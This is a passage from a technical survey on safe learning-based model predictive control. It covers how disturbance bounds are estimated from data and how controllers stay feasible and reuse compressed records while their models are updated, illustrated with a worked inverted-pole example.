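The safety margins of every mechanism above depend on a bound such as w̄. A learned controller has to estimate this bound from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state. It can enclose all the recorded residuals, fit a Gaussian process, train an ensemble of neural networks or use conformal prediction. All four approaches need some assumption about what was not recorded, and some of these assumptions are easier to test with data than others.

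### Enclosing every recorded residual

For the pole, the simplest uncertainty set is the interval from the smallest recorded residual to the largest:

W = [min r_i, max r_i], where r_i = x_{i+1} − 1.2x_i − u_i.

Zanon and Gros impose the same requirement on systems with many states, so RL may reshape the uncertainty set only if every recorded transition stays inside it. A designer who trusts the form of the model can instead use set-membership identification, which keeps every parameter value consistent with the recorded data.

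An uncertainty set that encloses the recorded data gives a hard guarantee only if the data already include the worst disturbance or the designer adds a large enough margin. Zanon and Gros assume that an infinite record would determine the true set exactly, but leave open how to justify this assumption.

A weaker, probabilistic statement is possible if the residuals are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Suppose 999 residuals have been recorded. After the next draw, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the largest, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. The new draw therefore falls outside the recorded range with probability 2/1000, whatever the distribution is.

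Now let the controller run for 500 steps. Every new residual stays inside the recorded range only if the largest and the smallest of all 1,499 draws are both among the first 999. The probability of that is

(999 × 998)/(1499 × 1498) ≈ 0.444,

so at least one of the 500 falls outside with a probability of about 56%. A set that covers each step with probability 99.8% covers the whole run with a probability of only 44%.

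Treating the 500 steps as independent would give a probability of 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%, of at least one miss. This is too high because all the steps share one recorded range. A narrow range tends to produce several misses in the same run, while a wide one usually produces none.

Reducing the chance of leaving the range to 1% over 500 steps would take about 99,000 records. For any fixed number of records, the chance of staying inside the range falls towards zero as the run gets longer. A hard constraint must hold indefinitely, so this argument cannot show that it will be met.

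The calculation also doesn't indicate how large a miss could be. If the wind is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest of 999 residuals is on average 0.0002 below the limit, and a margin of 0.001 covers both ends about 99% of the time. But the rare gusts of 0.15 described earlier would need a margin of about 0.05, and the records may not contain any gusts that show this.

Independence can be only partly tested. A clear correlation between successive residuals shows that they are not independent, but no test on past records can rule out a later change in the weather.

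### Gaussian-process bands

A single interval has to be wide enough for the worst state, even if the model is accurate almost everywhere else. A Gaussian process gives a band whose width depends on the state and input. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) models the next state as h(z) + g(z), where z combines the state and input, h is a known model and g is an unknown but fixed function. The residuals are noisy measurements of g.

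The designer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), a formula for how closely the values of g at z and z′ are related. Let y be the list of n residuals, K the matrix of kernel values between recorded points, k_n(z) the kernel values between z and those points, and λ the noise level. The estimate of g and its variance are

μ_n(z) = k_n(z)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹y,

σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹k_n(z).

The variance is small near the records and large far from them. Koller and colleagues use the band

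|g(z) − μ_{n−1}(z)| ≤ β_n σ_{n−1}(z), with β_n = B + 4λ√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here γ_n is the most information that n records could provide about g. B is an upper bound on the function norm of g, which measures g's complexity under the chosen kernel. Functions that are large or change rapidly have large norms. If B is valid and the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with standard deviation λ, the band contains g(z) for every z and every n at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

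Suppose the pole's dynamics contain an unknown term g(x) in addition to wind of up to 0.1. We measure both in units of 0.1, so that λ = 1, and let k(x, x) = 1 and B = 1, which implies that g never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. With δ = 0.01 and γ_n = 10, β_n is about 16.8. At a state far from all records, σ is 1 and the band is ±1.68, which is useless because we already assumed that g lies within ±0.1. A hundred records at one state reduce the band there to ±0.17, and it takes about 280 to make it narrower than ±0.1. With 10,000 records it is ±0.017, and the controller could plan at that state for a total disturbance of 0.117.

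In return, the guarantee covers the whole run. Koller and colleagues define safety as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the constraints hold at all times, and contrast this with the per-step probabilities usual in chance-constrained MPC. The stronger guarantee is possible because g is the same function throughout the run, so a band that contains g at one step contains it at every step. Wind, however, takes a new value at each step. Koller and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a deterministic system with noise only in the measurements. A controller for the windy pole would still need a hard bound w̄ in addition to the band.

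Koller and colleagues acknowledge that no such band is possible for arbitrary functions. The designer has to supply the kernel, the noise level and B, and cannot confirm any of them from the data.

### From one step to a trajectory

The band covers one step from a known state, but a plan needs sets that contain the system several steps ahead. Koller and colleagues enclose the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid, and compute the next ellipsoid from it. At each step they add an error of up to

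βσ(z̄) + ½L_∇h l² + L_g l,

where z̄ is the centre of the current ellipsoid and l is the greatest distance from it. L_g is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how steeply g can change, and L_∇h limits how quickly the slope of h can change. The last two terms grow with the ellipsoid, so a wide ellipsoid produces an even wider one. Feedback counteracts this growth, as it does in tube MPC. Koller and colleagues also derive a version that follows the slope of the estimate μ and needs Lipschitz constants only for known functions, although it still depends on β.

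This step-by-step method is pessimistic because it lets g take a new worst-case value within the band at every step. If g is +0.05 at a tilt of 0.4, it is +0.05 every time the pole returns to that tilt, but the ellipsoids also allow for −0.05 on the next visit.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, avoid most of this pessimism by drawing N complete functions from the Gaussian process and simulating each one. Each simulation uses the same function throughout. They prove that at least one of the functions is within ε of the true g everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

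N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^{−(C + φ(ε))}).

φ(ε) measures how unlikely a random function is to stay within ε of zero. C depends on the data and on B, and bounds how far the true function can be from the estimate.

The true trajectory can still drift away from the closest simulated one. Prajapat and colleagues therefore surround each simulated state with a ball. For a single state variable, its radius after k steps is

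(ε + w̄)(1 + L + L² + … + L^{k−1}),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. The union of the balls contains the true trajectory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without feedback, the pole has L = 1.2, and the sum 1 + L + … + L⁹ over ten steps is about 26. Without wind, a tolerance of ε = 0.01 therefore grows to 0.26. A band of ±0.05 propagated step by step would grow to 1.3, which is beyond the pole's limits. Wind of 0.1 would add another 2.6, so feedback is still necessary. With the feedback gain of 0.7 used earlier, L falls to 0.5 and the sum stays below 2 for any number of steps.

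The controller searches for one input sequence that satisfies tightened constraints for every sampled function, and discards functions that later measurements contradict. The difficulty is the number of samples, N. With δ = 0.01, the formula requires 784 functions if C + φ(ε) is 5, about 117,000 if it is 10, and over 2.5 billion if it is 20. As the tolerance ε shrinks, N grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε for the standard kernels. In theory, the designer can make ε as small as they like, but the computer has to simulate all the functions at every planning step.

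### Ensembles of neural networks

Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, so many RL systems instead use a probabilistic ensemble of E neural networks. The networks are trained on the same records, and each outputs a predicted next state μ_e and a noise variance Σ_e. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) turns such an ensemble into a predictive safety filter called UPSi.

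For one state variable, their formulas combine the networks as follows:

Σ̄ = 1 / average(1/Σ_e), the estimated noise variance,

μ̄ = Σ̄ × average(μ_e/Σ_e), the combined prediction,

Σ̂ = average((μ_e − μ̄)²), the disagreement between the networks,

G = Σ̄/(Σ̄ + Σ̂), the certainty.

The filter may plan only through the certain set, which consists of the states and inputs where G is at least a chosen threshold ξ. Suppose two networks each estimate a noise standard deviation of 0.05. At a point where they predict tilts of 0.42 and 0.44, G is 0.96. At a point where they predict 0.38 and 0.48, G is only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter could plan through the first point but not the second.

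However, the networks can agree and still be wrong. If both networks predict 0.42 and the true average is 0.6, G is exactly 1. Frauenknecht and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the combined prediction has negligible bias inside the certain set and that no network underestimates the noise there. Held-out records can test both assumptions at states the system has visited, but they are less informative about a new state where all the networks make the same extrapolation error.

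Within the certain set, UPSi surrounds the predicted trajectory with a tube. For one state variable, its half-width p follows

p_{n+1} = |F|p_n + √(ρΣ̄) + e_n,

where F is the slope of the dynamics including feedback, ρ limits the squared size of the noise relative to its variance, and e_n covers the error from treating the dynamics as linear. This is the tube recursion from robust MPC with learned quantities in place of 0.5 and 0.1. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every possible trajectory if their assumptions hold. They then simulated a cart balancing a pole 100,000 times, and the tube enclosed the simulated states throughout. For this test they assumed that the noise limit and two Lipschitz constants were known and that the model stayed within the certain set.

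These constants are often unknown in practice, so the training experiments used a simpler filter that had no feedback in its predictions and added variances instead of worst-case widths. For the pole, if the one-step half-width is 0.1, adding variances gives a half-width of 0.21 after three steps, but a steady wind of 0.1 moves the pole 0.364 away from the prediction, outside that range. The simpler filter also used soft constraints when its optimisation had no solution. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that these simplifications break the formal guarantee.

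Frauenknecht and colleagues trained policies on a pendulum with two state variables, a cart-pole with four and a drone with twelve, using eight random seeds. UPSi had fewer violations during exploration than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble filter without a certainty constraint, especially on the cart-pole and the drone. The policies performed about as well as those trained without a filter. This is good evidence that avoiding uncertain regions helps, but the theorem does not apply to the filter used in these experiments. They list the slow convergence of the optimisation as a main limitation.

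### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an error bound around any predictor, including a neural network whose internal workings nobody understands. The designer computes a score for each of n held-out records, such as the absolute residual, and sorts the scores. The bound q is the k-th smallest score, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The next score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 residuals and α = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest.

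The proof requires exchangeable data, which means that reordering the old and new records would not change their joint probability. It uses the same symmetry argument as the 2-in-1,000 calculation and has the same weakness, which is that misses can add up over a whole run. With α = 0.01, a run of 500 steps could have five misses on average.

A controller also breaks exchangeability because each input affects which states come next. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore use an adaptive version that adjusts its miss rate after every step:

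α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. A failure lowers α_t, which widens the next bound. After T steps, the observed failure rate differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + η)/(Tη).

This result needs no assumption about the data because the algorithm enforces it. After enough failures, α_t becomes so low that the bound is infinite and cannot fail. But the result applies only to the average failure rate, so all the failures could still come on the steps where they do the most harm.

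The ACoFi filter starts from a learned version of the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, in which positive values mean safe. At each step, it estimates the safety value of the task policy's proposed input. If the estimate is below a threshold, a learned safe policy takes over. The filter uses the next camera image to measure how far it overestimated safety. These errors set the conformal margin q in the threshold, so the filter intervenes earlier after recent overestimates.

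Huriot and colleagues claim only a soft guarantee that, in the long run, the task policy's inputs push the learned safety value below its limit on at most a fraction α of all steps. The learned value can be wrong, and nothing certifies the safe policy that takes over. Their theorem also does not establish their claim that the bound applies to the task policy's steps alone. If α is 0.2 and the task policy controls 58% of the steps, failures could occur on about 35% of the steps it controls without exceeding the bound over all steps.

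The experiments tested ACoFi with α = 0.2 on a simulated car that steers around obstacles towards a goal, and with several values of α on CarGoal, a harder benchmark. The table gives the average number of steps per run on which the learned safety value was below its limit. Runs lasted about 600 steps in the first test and 1,000 in CarGoal.

| Test | Task policy alone | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
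| Car, same dynamics as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Car, random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Car, random speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal, α = 0.1 | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 |

The car always reached its goals. Safety reduced task performance more in CarGoal, where the task policy alone reached 5.92 goals per run, compared with 1.16 for the fixed threshold and 0.80 for ACoFi.

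The adaptive threshold clearly helped in these tests, but the results are much better than its theorem guarantees. With η = 0.05, as in the car tests, and α_1 also at 0.2, the formula allows failures on up to about 137 of 600 steps (23%). The car never averaged more than 2.4 steps below the limit.

### Constants that data can refute but not confirm

Hard bounds on trajectories depend on constants such as the disturbance bound w̄, the Lipschitz constant L and the function-norm bound B. Safety requires an upper limit on each, but data alone provide only lower limits. The largest recorded residual is a lower limit on w̄, and the steepest slope between two noise-free records is a lower limit on L.

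The lower limit on B can jump after a single measurement. With the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−2(x − x′)²), a noise-free measurement of g = 0.05 at one tilt implies that the function norm is at least 0.05. If a second noise-free measurement finds g = −0.05 at a tilt only 0.1 away, the norm must be at least 0.50. A designer who had chosen B = 0.2 would learn only from the second measurement that it was too small. However many measurements there are, a function with a narrow spike between them can fit them all and have an arbitrarily large norm.

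B is especially hard to choose because it has no direct physical meaning. An engineer may be able to bound the wind using weather data, or the slope of a force using the properties of a spring. No sensor measures the function norm, which also depends on the kernel. Koller et al. and Prajapat et al. both assume that a valid B is known.

A very large B is safe but requires many more sampled functions. In Prajapat and colleagues' formula, C contains B²/2, so raising B from 2 to 4 adds 6 to the exponent and multiplies the required number by about 400.

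An earlier method computes safe sets directly from data using a Lipschitz constant, which Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe as hard to certify from finite data. Their paper, *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, replaces the constant with a probability distribution by assuming that the true dynamics are a random draw from a Gaussian process. They draw 1,000 functions that fit the records, measure how far each strays from the estimate relative to the local uncertainty, and use a high quantile of these distances as the width β. The resulting safe set is correct on the solver's grid with a chosen probability.

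On a system with random polynomial dynamics, Oh and colleagues' Gaussian process method recovered 92.4% of the true safe set with one kernel and 57.0% with a rougher one. The Lipschitz method recovered 11.4%, even though they computed its constant from the true dynamics. The polynomial system was not a draw from their Gaussian process, but the computed sets were still safe. With the rougher kernel, the largest error was 4.30, only slightly below the β of 4.44.

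This approach doesn't certify B, because the probability it gives is only as reliable as the assumed distribution. Assuming that the dynamics have a bounded norm also contradicts assuming that they are a typical random draw. As Prajapat and colleagues note, a function drawn from a Gaussian process lies outside the kernel's function space with probability one, so no finite B is valid for it. A designer can make either assumption, and the records may be equally consistent with both. How to justify a finite bound on the norm of a real machine's dynamics remains unresolved.

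## Keeping the controller feasible while it learns

No amount of recorded data can prove that a disturbance bound holds, and a new measurement may violate it, so a designer should expect to revise the model and its uncertainty set while the controller is running. Each revision changes the optimisation problem the controller solves next. The usual proof of recursive feasibility uses the current solution to construct a feasible one for the next step, and Zanon and Gros note that this proof is valid only while the parameters stay fixed.

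### Three ways to lose feasibility

The controller loses feasibility most abruptly when a residual falls outside the uncertainty set. In the earlier example, a gust of 0.15 leaves the pole at 0.9 and raises w̄ from 0.1 to 0.15, which shrinks the largest safe set from |x| ≤ 1 to |x| ≤ 0.75. If the wind stays at 0.15, the pole breaks its limit on the third step, at 1.009, even under full correction. Tube MPC can start from a smaller range of tilts under either bound. With the feedback gain of 0.7 and a 10-step horizon, it can start from tilts up to 0.90 under the old bound but only 0.69 under the new one.

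A learning step can leave the controller without a feasible plan even when the data are as expected. With N = 3, w̄ = 0.1 and a pole starting at a tilt of 0.6, the gain of 0.7 allows a feasible plan. If RL raises the gain to 1.2, the final limits loosen, as noted earlier. But the terminal law u = −1.2x reaches the motor's limit at a tilt of 0.25, so the terminal set shrinks, and the plan must end within 0.15 of zero instead of 0.225. The largest feasible starting tilt then falls from 0.65 to 0.57, so no feasible plan exists from 0.6.

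The designer may also replace the optimiser with a neural network, which computes an input much faster than a solver but only approximates the solution. At x = 1 with w̄ = 0.1, the only safe input is −0.3. If the network outputs −0.29, the worst wind pushes the pole to 1.01.

### Updates that the controller can refuse

Most RL updates are meant to improve performance, and the old parameters usually still fit all the recorded data. In that case, the controller can keep them until a change is safe. Zanon and Gros suggest three ways to do this: accept an update only if the new problem has a solution at the current state, shorten the step until a solution exists, or add feasibility as a constraint on the learning problem. In each case the new problem is feasible at the start, so the proof for fixed parameters applies again until the next update.

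Suppose the pole is at 0.9 with w̄ = 0.1, and an update would raise the model's growth factor from 1.2 to 1.25. Assume that the records fit both values and that the horizon is long enough to use nearly the whole safe set. For a growth factor a, the largest safe set extends to 0.2/(a − 1), which is 0.8 for a = 1.25, so the pole would be outside it. A controller that can only accept or reject the whole update will reject it and try again when the pole is closer to upright. A controller that can apply part of the update could first try half the step, but this gives a = 1.225 and a limit of 0.89, which is still too small. A quarter of the step gives a = 1.2125 and a limit of 0.94, so the controller can accept it.

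Adding a feasibility constraint to the update would give the largest acceptable factor, 1.222, directly. The constraint helps more when learning changes several parameters at once. If the same step also adjusts a cost weight, shortening the step to a quarter cuts that adjustment to a quarter too, although cost weights never affect feasibility. A constrained update can adjust the cost weight fully and limit only the growth factor. But the learning problem becomes harder, because the algorithm must find new parameters and a feasible plan at the same time.

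Checking feasibility also takes time. Each trial update requires new constraint limits and a new terminal set. In Zanon and Gros's partly optimised code, computing the limits took about twice as long as solving the MPC problem.

Zanon and Gros met no feasibility problems in their two simulations, but they say the issue needs deeper study. The simulations were a mild test. One, a two-state linear system, ran for 200 steps and started with a larger uncertainty set than necessary, so the early updates loosened the constraints, which is unlikely to remove a solution. In the other, an industrial evaporation process that ran for 10,000 samples, the uncertainty set did grow, but two examples give little evidence of how often an update fails.

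The same researchers then worked on the theory in three papers. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) presents a technique for keeping the system safe throughout learning, but works it out only for linear robust MPC. *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* (2021) specifies a set of parameters that guarantee safety and stability for linear tube MPC, on conditions that include the terminal set staying invariant under the feedback law. *Learning for MPC with stability & safety guarantees* (Gros and Zanon, 2022) gives a formal theory of how to maintain safety and stability when the parameters are updated. The theory covers robust MPC in general and any learning method that updates the parameters online, although the paper's simulations use linear tube MPC.

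Other methods require less of the model but give only a probabilistic guarantee. *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022) uses data to predict which MPC parameters produce a safe controller, and restricts updates to those parameters. *Safe and Stable Closed-Loop Learning for Neural-Network-Supported Model Predictive Control* (2024) tunes the parameters through trials on the system, each of which meets a stability condition with at least a chosen probability. It leaves recursive feasibility to robust MPC. According to the paper, MPC respects the input limits under any parameters but may not respect the state limits.

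### Separating safety from learning

Acceptance tests are unnecessary if learning changes only parts of the controller that do not affect feasibility. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2011) uses two models in one optimisation. A learned model predicts the cost of each plan, while a nominal model with a bounded error checks the constraints, so errors in the learned model, however large, cannot make a feasible plan infeasible.

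*Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function* (2021) proves that if a solution exists now, one exists at the next step for every value the learned parameters might take. The proof is for a variant in which the planned next state must lie in an invariant set, with enough margin for the wind. For the pole with w̄ = 0.1 and the law u = −0.7x, the invariant set is |x| ≤ 0.43, so the planned next tilt must be within 0.33. This law then provides a feasible plan wherever the wind takes the pole. The constraint restricts the pole to less than half its range, although a gain of 0.3 would make the whole range invariant.

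A controller with a fixed safety model cannot use new data to relax its safety margins. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) presents a method that can, for linear systems with bounded disturbances and known bounds on the uncertain parameters. The method uses set-membership identification, in which new data can only rule out parameter values. A plan that is safe for every value in the old set is also safe for every value in the updated set, so an update never removes a feasible plan.

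Suppose the designer knows that the pole's growth factor is between 1.15 and 1.25. The worst case, 1.25, gives a safe set of 0.8. If the recorded data rule out everything above 1.22, the safe set grows to 0.91, and every earlier plan remains valid. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger also use earlier backup plans to enlarge the safe set, which compensates for a short horizon. They test the method on systems with up to 16 states.

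However, the initial bounds must be correct. If the true factor is 1.3, outside them, the records may eventually rule out every value in the set, and the proof provides no way to enlarge the set again.

### Changing the policy gradually

Two policies that are each safe on their own can break a limit when the controller switches between them. Suppose w̄ = 0.1 and the pole starts at zero. Policy A applies u = −0.3x, which keeps the tilt within 1. Policy B measures the last gust and applies −1.2 times its value, which cancels that gust's effect one step later and keeps the tilt within 0.1. After 15 steps of steady wind under policy A, the tilt is 0.79. If the controller then switches to policy B and the wind continues, the next two tilts are 0.93 and 1.10, because policy B cancels the new gusts but doesn't correct the tilt that built up under policy A.

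*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) studies policies like B, which compute the input from the last H disturbances. Li, Das and colleagues limit the change in the policy's coefficients to Δ_M per step and tighten the state constraints by an extra margin proportional to Δ_M√H. If every version of the policy satisfies the tightened constraints, the system stays within its limits while the policy changes.

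The route between policies also matters, because each new model estimate has its own set of safe policies. Each set is convex, so a straight path between two policies in the same set stays inside it. But a straight path from an old policy in one set to a new policy in another can leave both. Li and colleagues' SafeTransit algorithm therefore moves first to an intermediate policy in both sets, then to the new one. If the policy can move at most Δ_M = 0.01 per step, covering a total distance of 1 takes at least 100 steps. Halving Δ_M halves the extra margin but doubles the minimum time.

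Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finds a feasible policy under two main conditions. The initial problem must be feasible with some margin, and quantities such as the exploration noise and the model's error bound must not increase from one learning episode to the next. The input limits then hold with certainty. The state limits hold with at least a chosen probability, because the true model might lie outside the estimated range. The proof covers linear systems that start at or near equilibrium and are stable, either naturally or through a known feedback law.

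### When the data force an update

A controller can reject an update that would only improve performance, but it can't safely reject one prompted by a residual outside the uncertainty set, because that residual shows the set is too small. If the controller kept w̄ at 0.1 after measuring the gust of 0.15, it would still find plans, but those plans would not account for a gust of that size.

If the controller cannot certify a new plan, it can continue with the last certified one and then hand over to a backup controller, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter does. Koller and colleagues prepare for this by planning two trajectories that share the same first input. The performance trajectory is planned to accomplish the task, and the safety trajectory shows that the system could still return to a region from which a known backup controller keeps it within its limits.

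A saved plan works well if the solver fails or an optional update is infeasible, because the assumptions behind the plan still hold, but an outlying gust breaks those assumptions. If the pole is at 0.9 and later gusts never exceed 0.1, full correction brings it back inside 0.75 within six steps, and the guarantee for w̄ = 0.15 applies again. Until then, a run of 0.15 gusts could still push the pole past its limit. Zanon and Gros say that safety typically recovers quickly because the parameters adjust at once, but the pole takes longer to recover than the parameters do.

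Complete protection would require keeping the pole where it could withstand the larger gust, which amounts to assuming w̄ = 0.15 from the start.

The other response is to soften the state constraints. Zanon and Gros give each one a slack variable σ, which measures how far the plan exceeds the limit, and add a penalty ρσ to the cost. The input limits stay hard. The softened problem always has a solution. The penalty is exact, so for a large enough finite ρ, this solution is the same as the original problem's whenever the original has one.

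Suppose the controller at x = 0.9 minimises u² while keeping the predicted tilt within 0.9, which requires u ≤ −0.18. The softened problem is to

minimise u² + ρσ, where σ = max(0, u + 0.18).

Weakening the input slightly from −0.18 lowers the objective by 0.36 per unit of input but adds a penalty of ρ per unit, so any ρ above 0.36 gives an input of exactly −0.18. With ρ = 0.3, the input is −0.15 and the plan exceeds the limit by 0.03. The required ρ depends on the state, and at x = 1 it is 0.6. The designer therefore needs a value large enough for every state the system may visit.

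Softening the constraints lets the optimiser keep running but doesn't guarantee safety. With the pole at 0.9 and w̄ = 0.15, the softened controller finds a solution at every step and, if ρ is high enough, applies the full correction of −0.3. The steady wind still pushes the pole past its limit on the third step. This is better than applying no input, which would let the pole reach 1.23 after one step. An operator can also use the nonzero slack as a warning before the violation, but by then the pole is already outside its safe set.

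### Replacing the optimiser with a neural network

The difference between a network's output and the optimiser's acts like extra wind. If the designer can prove that this error is at most 0.01, designing the pole's optimiser for w̄ = 0.11 instead of 0.1 restores the guarantee, though the safe set shrinks from 1 to 0.95. The bound is hard to prove because it must hold at every state, including untested ones. A safety filter behind the network avoids this proof but brings back some of the computation that the network was meant to remove.

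Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, try to certify the network itself. Differentiable predictive control trains a policy by simulating it on a known model and differentiating the total cost with respect to the network's weights, so it doesn't need solved MPC problems to imitate. Wu and Drgoňa begin with soft penalties, then add a loss that encourages the policy to satisfy a barrier condition with a positive margin

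r(x) = b(x⁺) − (1 − γ)b(x),

with b and γ as in the barrier-function filter.

If the margin r changes by at most L per unit of distance, the barrier condition holds everywhere within a distance r/L of a trained state, so each trained state has a ball of certified states around it. If the balls cover every safe state that the system can reach, the policy never breaks a limit and needs no optimiser or filter at run time. Wu and Drgoňa argue that finitely many balls are enough because this set of states is closed and bounded.

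For the pole without wind, take b(x) = 1 − |x|, γ = 0.1 and a network that has learned u = −0.3x. The next tilt is 0.9x, and the margin is 0.1 at every state. Wu and Drgoňa's formula for L gives 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.4, so each ball has a radius of about 0.042, and 24 evenly spaced states cover the interval. With twelve state variables, each ranging from −1 to 1, covering the states would take at least 24^12 balls of this radius, or about 4 × 10^16. Wind makes the task harder by reducing the margin. A wind bound of 0.05 would halve the pole's margin, and a bound of 0.1 would remove it. The theorem assumes an exact, deterministic model, which excludes wind.

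Wu and Drgoňa call their main theorem an existence result and leave bounds on the required number of samples to future work. In tests on a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles, violations on 1,000 new maps fell as the training set grew and reached zero with 1,000 training maps. For an unstable linear system with two state variables, 100 training samples were enough to avoid violations in 1,000 test runs. These runs started within ±2, while the limits were ±16. The results are encouraging, but zero violations in 1,000 independent runs is compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.3% and doesn't establish that the balls cover the safe set.

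Retraining undermines Wu and Drgoňa's conclusion that more samples never increase the probability of a violation. They reason that each new sample adds a ball to those already there, but retraining on that sample changes the policy, which can change the margin at every old sample, so existing balls can shrink or disappear. The covering condition can certify a finished network, but the designer would have to check it again after every update.

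### Safe updates can still stall

A zero-length step passes every acceptance test because the old problem is still feasible. The safety guarantee would therefore hold even if the controller rejected every update and learned nothing.

Stalling is most likely when the task keeps the system near a limit. If the task holds the pole at 0.9, the controller will reject the growth factor of 1.25 at every step. Under the old model, four steps of full correction would bring the pole within 0.8 even against the worst wind, and the controller could then accept the update. But the acceptance rules don't make it leave the state that its cost function favours. In a larger system, it may also be hard to tell whether such a detour exists or is worth taking.

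The parameter set in Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger's method never grows, but it may stop shrinking if the system keeps visiting the same few states.

Li and colleagues come closest to guaranteeing both safety and progress. Each of their policy transitions finishes within a computable number of steps, and they bound the total performance lost to learning. But they assume linear dynamics, independent disturbances and a small initial model error, and they guarantee only probabilistically that the state stays within its limits. None of these methods guarantees both feasible updates and continued learning for a nonlinear system under hard constraints. Such a method would also need uncertainty estimates that stay reliable under continual updates, which Schoellig and colleagues list as a direction for future work.

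## Reusing recorded data when the model changes

A controller that revises its model still has the records it collected under the old one. Some would be difficult or dangerous to collect again, such as the pole's response to a strong gust near its limit, so the designer wants to keep using them, here to bound the disturbance rather than to train a policy. But a system sampled 100 times per second produces 8.64 million transitions a day, and Zanon and Gros require every one to stay inside the set the controller plans for. Checking them all at each learning step soon becomes impractical, so the controller has to discard most of them, and which ones it can discard depends on the model.

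### Compressing the records to a few residuals

Zanon and Gros compress the data in two steps. The first replaces each transition (x, u, x⁺) with its residual under a fixed linear model. For a drone with twelve states and four inputs, this reduces each record from 28 numbers to 12. This compression requires using the same uncertainty set for all states and inputs, because the state and input can't be recovered from the residual alone.

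The second step keeps only the vertices of the residuals' convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For the pole, the hull is an interval and its vertices are the smallest and largest residuals. For a system with two states, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the residuals, and the vertices are the residuals where the band bends.

When a new residual ŵ arrives, the controller has to find out whether it lies inside the hull of the stored vertices w_1, …, w_k. It solves a linear program:

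minimise z_1 + … + z_k

subject to z_1w_1 + … + z_kw_k = ŵ and every z_i ≥ 0.

If the minimum is at most 1, the residual is inside and the controller discards it. If the minimum is larger, or no weights satisfy the conditions, the residual is outside and becomes a new vertex. With vertices at −0.07 and 0.08, a residual of 0.06 needs a weight of 0.75 on the second vertex, so the controller discards it. A residual of 0.11 needs a weight of 1.375, so the controller keeps it.

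The test works only if the hull contains zero. If it does and the weights add up to 0.75, the remaining 0.25 can go to the point zero, which makes ŵ an ordinary weighted average of points in the hull. If the vertices were 0.02 and 0.08, a residual of 0.01 would pass with a weight of 0.125 on 0.08, even though it lies outside the hull. Zanon and Gros consider the condition mild because standard model-fitting methods leave residuals on both sides of zero.

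This compression loses nothing as long as the model stays fixed. The uncertainty set is defined by linear inequalities, and each discarded residual is a weighted average of vertices, so it satisfies any linear inequality that all the vertices satisfy. Any uncertainty set that contains the vertices therefore contains the discarded residuals too. Every vertex is needed, because for each one there is an inequality that only that vertex violates.

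The hull of the pole's residuals never has more than two vertices, but with two or more states the number can grow without limit. For example, if all the residuals have the same length and point in different directions, each one is a vertex. In Zanon and Gros's 200-step simulation, the disturbances came from an octagon, and the hull of the recorded residuals had 28 sides. They suggest replacing the hull with a simpler set that encloses it, which would make the controller somewhat more conservative, and leave the method to future work. A square around a disc of radius 0.1 takes four numbers to store, but its corners are 0.141 from the centre, so the controller would guard against disturbances up to 41% larger than any real one.

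### How a new model undoes the compression

Four records from the pole show what happens when learning raises the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.25.

| Record | x | u | x⁺ | Residual with factor 1.2 | Residual with factor 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| B | −1 | 0.3 | −0.84 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.07 | 0.075 |

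Under the old model, the residuals run from −0.07 to 0.08, so the controller keeps the two extreme records, C and A, and discards B and D. Even if it stored C and A as full transitions and recomputed their residuals under the new model, the interval would run only from −0.07 to 0.04, whereas the complete data give −0.07 to 0.11. The value 0.11 comes from B, which the controller discarded because it was in the interior under the old model.

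The error makes the controller certify tilts that are too large. With a symmetric bound of 0.07, it would certify tilts up to 0.23/0.25 = 0.92, whereas the bound of 0.11 allows only 0.76. From a tilt of 0.92, two consecutive disturbances of 0.11 would move the pole to 0.96 and then to 1.01, even with full correction.

In general, if learning changes the model matrices A and B and the offset b to Ã, B̃ and b̃, each residual changes by

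(A − Ã)x + (B − B̃)u + (b − b̃).

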